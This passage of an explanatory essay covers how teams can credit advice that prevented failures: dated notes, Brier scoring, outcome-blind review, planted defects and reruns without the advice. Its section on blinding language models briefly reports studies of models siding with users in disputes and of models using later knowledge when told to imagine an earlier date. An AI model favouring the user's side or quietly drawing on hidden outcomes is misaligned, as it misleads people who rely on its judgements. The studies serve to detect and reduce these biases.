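A manager who decides after a quiet release that there was never any danger may sound much like METR, but usually lacks the kind of evidence METR had. METR's judgement also doesn't imply that the safeguards are useless or that Anthropic was wrong to pay for them. They may matter more as models become more capable, because limited capability will then explain less of the low risk, and the safeguards will have to prevent harm in conditions that past releases haven't tested.

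## Methods that give avoided mistakes their due

METR could study the capabilities of Anthropic's models without waiting for a catastrophe. A software team can also assess a warning using evidence that doesn't depend on how the release turns out, but it has to start collecting that evidence before anyone makes the fix.

### Writing the warning down

The easiest method is to write a dated note. In the software example, the reviewer would record the 20% risk, the cost of a failure, and the price and expected effect of the fix. The team would add what it had planned to do before it heard the warning.

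If the original figure is written down, nobody has to remember it. A manager who can see that the team made the fix has less reason to treat ten releases without problems as ten tests of whether the warning was right. If the record shows that the team had planned to release the change without the fix, its members can't easily claim later that they would have found the defect anyway.

The date matters because people misremember when they came to believe something. Roese and Vohs describe a 2009 experiment by Fessel, Epstude and Roese in which participants repeatedly estimated how likely an outcome was as events unfolded. After learning the outcome, they remembered how their confidence had grown but dated each increase too early. If a reviewer reports a defect on Wednesday, the team could sincerely but wrongly remember suspecting it on Monday.

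A note can correct a false memory, but a manager may still read the 20% estimate and decide that the reviewer was foolish to write it. The evidence that notes would earn advisers more credit is therefore indirect. Each note takes only a few minutes to write, though some managers may not want a document that a court could read after a failure.

### Scoring the probability

An evaluator with a file of numerical warnings can check them against events. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a single forecast in its simplest form,

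Brier score = (p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The evaluator averages the scores over many forecasts, and lower is better. A 20% forecast of failure scores 0.04 if the release stays up (0.20²) and 0.64 if it fails (0.80²).

The score rewards honest forecasts. If the true chance is q, someone who always says p will score on average

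(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Forecasters can't reduce q(1 − q), which comes from chance, but they can reduce the rest to zero by making p equal to q. Saying 20% when the risk is 1% adds 0.036 to the average score.

The method breaks down once people act on a forecast. Suppose the reviewer's 20% is correct for each of 100 releases, and a sceptic says 1%. These are their scores if failures occur at the expected rate:

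| | Failures | Reviewer's score | Sceptic's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team ignores every warning | 20 | 0.160 | 0.196 |
| Team makes every fix | 1 | 0.046 | 0.010 |

When the team listens, the sceptic wins easily, although the reviewer was right about the unfixed releases.

An evaluator could score only the warnings that the team ignored, since no fix changed those outcomes, but those are probably the warnings that looked least serious. The reviewer could also give a separate forecast for the fixed release, which the evaluator can score fairly, but that tests the 1% forecast for the fixed release and not the 20% forecast for the unfixed one. It is better for the reviewer to forecast something the team can check before it makes the fix, such as that the unfixed version will crash on a test copy under double the normal traffic. The main drawback is the time this takes, because an evaluator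 can learn little about anyone's skill from a few forecasts.

### Hiding the result from the evaluator

In an outcome-blind review, people assess a decision without being told how it turned out. A colleague collects what the adviser knew at the time, removes everything written later, and passes the file to an evaluator from another team. The evaluator then grades whether the 20% estimate was reasonable and whether the fix was worth making. This deals with both hindsight bias and outcome bias, because a result the evaluator doesn't know can't distort either judgement.

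Asking evaluators to concentrate on the reasoning is not enough. Van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, had 62 supervisors of trainee doctors in Rotterdam assess six fictional cases. In each case, the trainee settled on a diagnosis without considering a plausible alternative; in one, for example, the trainee treated pneumonia without testing for a blood clot in the lung. The two versions of each case differed only in the last paragraph, where the patient either recovered or turned out to have the other illness.

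The supervisors gave the trainees an average of 6.26 out of 10 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient did not. The Dutch pass mark is 6, so the outcome moved the average from a pass to a fail. Yet 97% of the supervisors' written feedback was about the trainee's process, and their scores did not change significantly when they graded again after writing it. Every group learned the outcome, so the study can't show which average is closer to an outcome-blind grade.

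A result can also affect how many faults an evaluator finds. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises a trial by Emerson and colleagues in which 210 journal reviewers assessed a fabricated study that reported either a positive finding or no difference. According to Science News' *Journal bias*, the researchers had planted five errors in each version. Global Family Doctor's *Positive outcome bias in peer review of journal submissions* reports that reviewers found an average of 0.85 errors in the no-difference version and 0.41 in the positive one. They also scored the methods section lower in the no-difference version (7.53 against 8.24), although the text was identical.

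Withholding the result is safer than asking an evaluator to ignore it. In Kamin and Rachlinski's flood experiment, the judge's warning about hindsight made no difference. People can correct for hindsight to some extent, however. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler, 2022) reports that participants who had answered in hindsight gave lower probabilities when they had to answer again as if they didn't know the result. But an evaluator who tries to ignore a result can't tell how much it still influences them.

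Outcome-blind review takes time, and in a small team everyone may already know what happened. If managers order reviews only after failures, the evaluator can also guess the result, so the files should include releases where nothing went wrong. After recording a grade, the evaluator can learn the result and revise the grade, but only by naming something new that the result revealed about what the adviser knew. This preserves the use of results that Baron and Hershey defended as legitimate.

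### Blinding a language model

Developers can hide information from a language model completely by starting a new session without it. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) compared this with telling a model to ignore the information. The study used 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's race and gender. It measured how far each answer was from the answer the same model gave without seeing those details.

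The table gives the average distance, measured in the log-odds of answering "yes":

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know | 5.46 | 9.24 |

The instructions partly reduced the models' average preference for particular groups, but they moved individual answers further from the blinded ones. Asking a model to rewrite the case without race and gender, and then to consider only the new version, also left its answers further from the blinded ones than giving no instruction did. Showing the model its blinded copy's answer did work, and the model usually adopted that answer.

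Christian and Mazor also tested whether models side with the user in a dispute. GPT-4.1 adopted its blinded copy's verdict 83% of the time when the verdict favoured the user and 76% when it did not. A company that uses a model to grade advice should therefore record the blinded answer as the grade, rather than let a model that knows the result decide whether to accept it.

These experiments did not test hindsight or outcome bias, and newer models have surpassed both models they used. The newer models in Jhang's test could ignore an outcome when told to, at least when estimating probabilities. But deleting the sentence that states the outcome takes almost no effort, so there is little reason to rely on an instruction to ignore it.

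A study of AI agents examines something closer to outcome bias. Some agents write a lesson after each task and read it before the next. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, gave 11 models a choice of two tools and a log showing that one succeeded 80–93% of the time and the other 50–70%. In some cases, the previous run had used the better tool and failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from that failure, and a fresh session of the same model read it and chose a tool.

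The fresh session chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time after reading the lesson, compared with 0.4% after reading an irrelevant note. Telling the lesson writer to judge the decision only by what was known beforehand reduced the rate to 7.5%. A different instruction, worded the same way after successes and failures, allowed the writer to conclude that nothing needed to change and reduced the rate to 3.1%. Nakayashiki did not test lessons written without knowledge of the result.

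The effect was clear in six models and below ten percentage points in the other five. It was much larger when the log included no statement that failures were independent, and without that statement, avoiding a tool that has just failed is easier to defend. Still, a team that reviews its own failures could use the idea by adding "no change needed" to its review form.

### Imagining other endings

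When everyone already knows the result, an evaluator can explain how things could have turned out differently, which psychologists call considering the opposite. Roese and Vohs describe a 1988 study by Arkes and colleagues in which physicians read about a patient's symptoms and learned the correct diagnosis. Those who had to give a reason why each possible diagnosis might have been right showed less hindsight bias than the others, though they still showed some.

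After a release with no problems, the manager would write down two or three ways it could have failed without the fix. A manager who is asked for more and struggles to think of them may decide that a failure was never likely.

The exercise takes minutes and has support from studies in medicine, accounting and law. It also prompts the manager to think about a failure that never happened, which they might otherwise not do. But a failure that is easy to imagine is not necessarily likely, so the manager should use the explanations to question a feeling of certainty and not to estimate the risk.

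Choosing an expert evaluator is a less dependable remedy. The 1991 meta-analysis of hindsight bias found less of it among experts, but the 2004 meta-analysis found no relation between expertise and the bias. Roese and Vohs think expertise helps only where feedback is clear and frequent, but people who judge preventive advice seldom get such feedback.

### Logging near misses

A log of near misses gives the team something to count when there are few failures. Sandman (2014), a risk communication consultant, warns that it may backfire, because most people find near misses reassuring. He thinks safety professionals react differently because they know roughly how many near misses occur for each accident. People who don't know this ratio treat every near miss as evidence that the danger is small.

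Suppose the team knows that one in five releases using more than 95% of the available memory will crash. If the reviewer's advice cuts the number of such releases from 20 a year to five, the team can expect about three fewer crashes a year.

Sandman also points out that after an accident, investigators usually find earlier near misses, but they don't count similar ones that weren't followed by an accident. Staff should therefore log near misses on every system as they occur, and record how close each came to causing harm. They will do this only if managers don't punish them for it.

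The near-miss log is most useful when advice changes a system with a history of trouble, because good advice prevents near misses too. In his column, Sandman advises readers on how to describe near misses, but he doesn't test whether logging them prevents accidents or earns anyone credit.

### Planting known errors

An evaluator can work around the missing counterfactual by planting a mistake for the expert to catch. If someone secretly adds a defect to a change, the team knows it was there and can see whether the reviewer finds it.

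Airport X-ray machines occasionally project the image of a weapon or bomb into a passenger's bag, and the system records whether the security officer reports it. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million such images shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years.

Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the differences between officers' scores that reflects real differences in skill. About 100 images per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first impression, as long as officers missed at least a tenth of the images. For decisions that affect someone's job, they recommend at least 0.8, which took between 159 and 211 images per officer in the first five half-years. As officers improved or came to recognise the images, their scores bunched together near the top and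 the airport needed more images.

The scores also predicted how well officers did when testers tried to smuggle real prohibited items through. An officer whose detection rate for planted images was one standard deviation higher had about 46% higher odds of catching a tester. But officers found planted images more often than real items, so a 90% score doesn't mean an officer would stop 90% of real threats.

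Academic journals have tried the same method, and their reviewers did less well. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* describes a trial in which the medical journal BMJ sent 607 reviewers three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors inserted. Reviewers found, on average, about three or fewer of the nine major errors, according to *Keep calm and carry on*.

Suppose a software reviewer finds 14 of 20 planted defects, or 70%, along with seven real ones. If real defects are as hard to find as planted ones, there were about ten, and the reviewer missed about three. The airport results suggest that real ones are harder to find, so the reviewer probably missed more. Because the sample is only 20 planted defects, the reviewer's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%.

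Planting defects takes skilled work, and the team must remove every one before release. The method also covers only dangers that somebody thought to plant, which may exclude the unusual ones that a company most needs an expert to catch.

### Leaving some warnings unfixed

The most direct test of a warning is to leave the problem alone and see what happens. This is sometimes the right decision even for a manager who fully believes the reviewer. For example, a $20,000 fix that cuts the risk of failure from 20% to 1% pays for itself only if a failure would cost more than about $105,000. If a failure would cost less than that, the team should not buy the fix.

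Suppose the team leaves 14 such releases unfixed and none fails. If the risk was 20% each time, and the releases were independent, the chance of no failures was 0.8¹⁴, or about 4%. If the risk was 1%, the chance was about 87%. The reviewer may have been unlucky, but a manager who first thought the two risks equally likely should now put only about a 5% probability on the reviewer being right.

The test can also support the reviewer's judgement. If each release has a 20% risk of failing, there is an 80% chance that at least two of the 14 will fail, compared with less than 1% if the risk is 1%.

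If the reviewer is right and each failure would cost $50,000, leaving all 14 unfixed would cost $140,000 on average. Fixing them all would cost $287,000, including the small remaining risk of failure. For releases where a failure would cost $500,000, the same test would cost about $1 million more than making the fixes.

Results from minor systems may not apply to major ones, because a reviewer could overestimate risks in simple software and still be right about the payment system. To measure how well the fixes work, the team also needs similar releases that include them. It should choose at random which releases get the fixes, so that those with and without them have similar risks.

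Withholding a precaution to test it is unethical if the precaution probably works and the people who go without it could suffer serious harm and have not agreed to the risk. For example, a hospital shouldn't ignore a pharmacist's warning about a drug overdose to find out whether the pharmacist was right. Clinical trials can be acceptable because patients consent, doctors are unsure which treatment is better, and someone can stop the trial early.

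The test is also impractical for rare harms. To show with similar confidence that a risk is below one in 10,000, an organisation would need about 30,000 harm-free cases without the precaution. It has to rely instead on test copies, planted errors, or places that happened not to take the precaution.

### Rerunning decisions without the AI's advice

Unlike a person, an AI agent can decide again as if it had never heard a warning. If a company has kept everything an agent saw when it approved or delayed a release, it can delete the AI adviser's warning from that record and ask a fresh copy of the agent to decide again. This can show how a single detail affected a single decision, as Christian and Mazor point out about bias. Nakayashiki's experiment used the same approach, giving fresh sessions the same log with different notes.

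Suppose an AI adviser gave ten warnings and the agent made all ten fixes. In the reruns without the warnings, the agent made four of those fixes anyway. The adviser therefore changed six decisions, and at $75,000 each, its advice was worth $450,000. Counting all ten warnings would overstate its value at $750,000. The company should repeat each rerun several times, because the agent may not always give the same answer.

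A rerun shows what the agent would have decided, but not whether the release would have failed. The $450,000 figure still depends on the 20% being correct, unless the company can also run the unfixed software on a test copy.

For well-known events, the model may also have learned the outcome in training. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, describe a model that was asked whether news of a government loan in July 2020 was good for Kodak's shares. It answered "good" with complete confidence, and the shares rose 318% the next day. The model could have reasoned its way to that answer or drawn on reports of the rise in its training data. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) likewise warns that apparent skill in tests on past events may be hindsight.

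Telling a model what date to imagine doesn't reliably stop it from using later information. In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) asked models to suppose that it was a week before an unexpected event, such as a disaster, and to give the event's exact date. GPT-4o gave the correct date 67% of the time, and still did so 38% of the time when told not to use later information. In another test, which asked for share prices a year ahead, the same instruction cut GPT-4o's leaks from 87% to 7%. But its forecasts also moved much further from those of human analysts, so it had partly avoided the leaks by giving worse answers.

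These were 2024 models, but leaving the result out of the prompt can't remove it from any model's training data. Companies should rerun cases from after the model's training ended, or private cases that were not in its training data.

Other errors can make the adviser look too good or too bad. If an engineer tidied up the code because of the warning, deleting the warning from the file leaves part of its effect in place, so the rerun understates the adviser's value. If staff check less carefully because they know an AI will review their work, a rerun without the AI overstates its value, because they would have checked more without it.

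### Advisers who warn of everything

Any system that gives credit for averted harm will attract people who claim to have averted a great deal of it. The records used to credit good advisers must therefore also make it possible to identify alarmists.

Suppose ten of 100 releases each carry a 20% risk of failure and the rest carry almost none. A reviewer warns about only those ten, while an alarmist puts the risk at 20% for all 100. Both can claim to have warned of every failure.

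| | Reviewer | Alarmist |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of following every warning | $200,000 | $2 million |
| Expected loss prevented | $950,000 | $950,000 |
| Net value | $750,000 | −$1.05 million |
| Expected Brier score if nobody acts | 0.016 | 0.052 |

Evaluators can identify an adviser who raises too many false alarms only by counting all the adviser's warnings as well as the mistakes the adviser caught. Advisers who say that something "could fail" without giving a probability are hard to prove wrong, so the team should insist on a number. It should also record failures that came without a warning, because otherwise an adviser could look accurate by staying silent.

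Tests that use planted errors also need to measure false alarms, because a code reviewer who finds every defect but objects to 95% of the sound changes is not much help. Buser and colleagues could not do this because the airport's system did not distinguish false alarms from bags that officers rejected for other reasons, such as too much liquid. A software team can do it by mixing thoroughly checked changes with the ones that contain planted defects and counting how often reviewers object to the sound changes.

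A manager can identify an alarmist fastest from releases that ship without fixes. In the earlier example, a manager needed 167 quiet releases with fixes to stop paying the alarmist, but would have needed only eight without them.

### A procedure for a team

A team could combine these methods in the steps below. Those supported mainly by reasoning may still be worth taking, since most require little effort.

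| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| 1. Before acting, record the date, the probability of harm with and without the fix, the costs, and what the team would otherwise do. | Reasoning. Experiments show that people misremember their estimates, not that notes earn advisers more credit. |
| 2. Try the unfixed version on a test copy where possible. | Reasoning |
| 3. If a fix costs more than it is expected to save, skip it and score the forecast. | Reasoning and arithmetic |
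| 4. Log near misses as they occur, with how close each came to harm. | Reasoning. Experiments show only that the description affects how people respond. |
| 5. Plant defects among sound changes, and count both catches and false alarms. | Field data from airports for the catches; reasoning for the false alarms and for software |
| 6. Have someone who doesn't know the result grade a sample of warnings, including some that ended quietly. | Experiments show that knowing the result changes grades. Applying this to preventive advice is reasoning. |
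| 7. Reveal the result, and write down two or three other ways things could have gone before changing any grade. | Experiments on hindsight bias |
| 8. Report each adviser's warnings, catches, misses, false alarms and costs together. | Reasoning |
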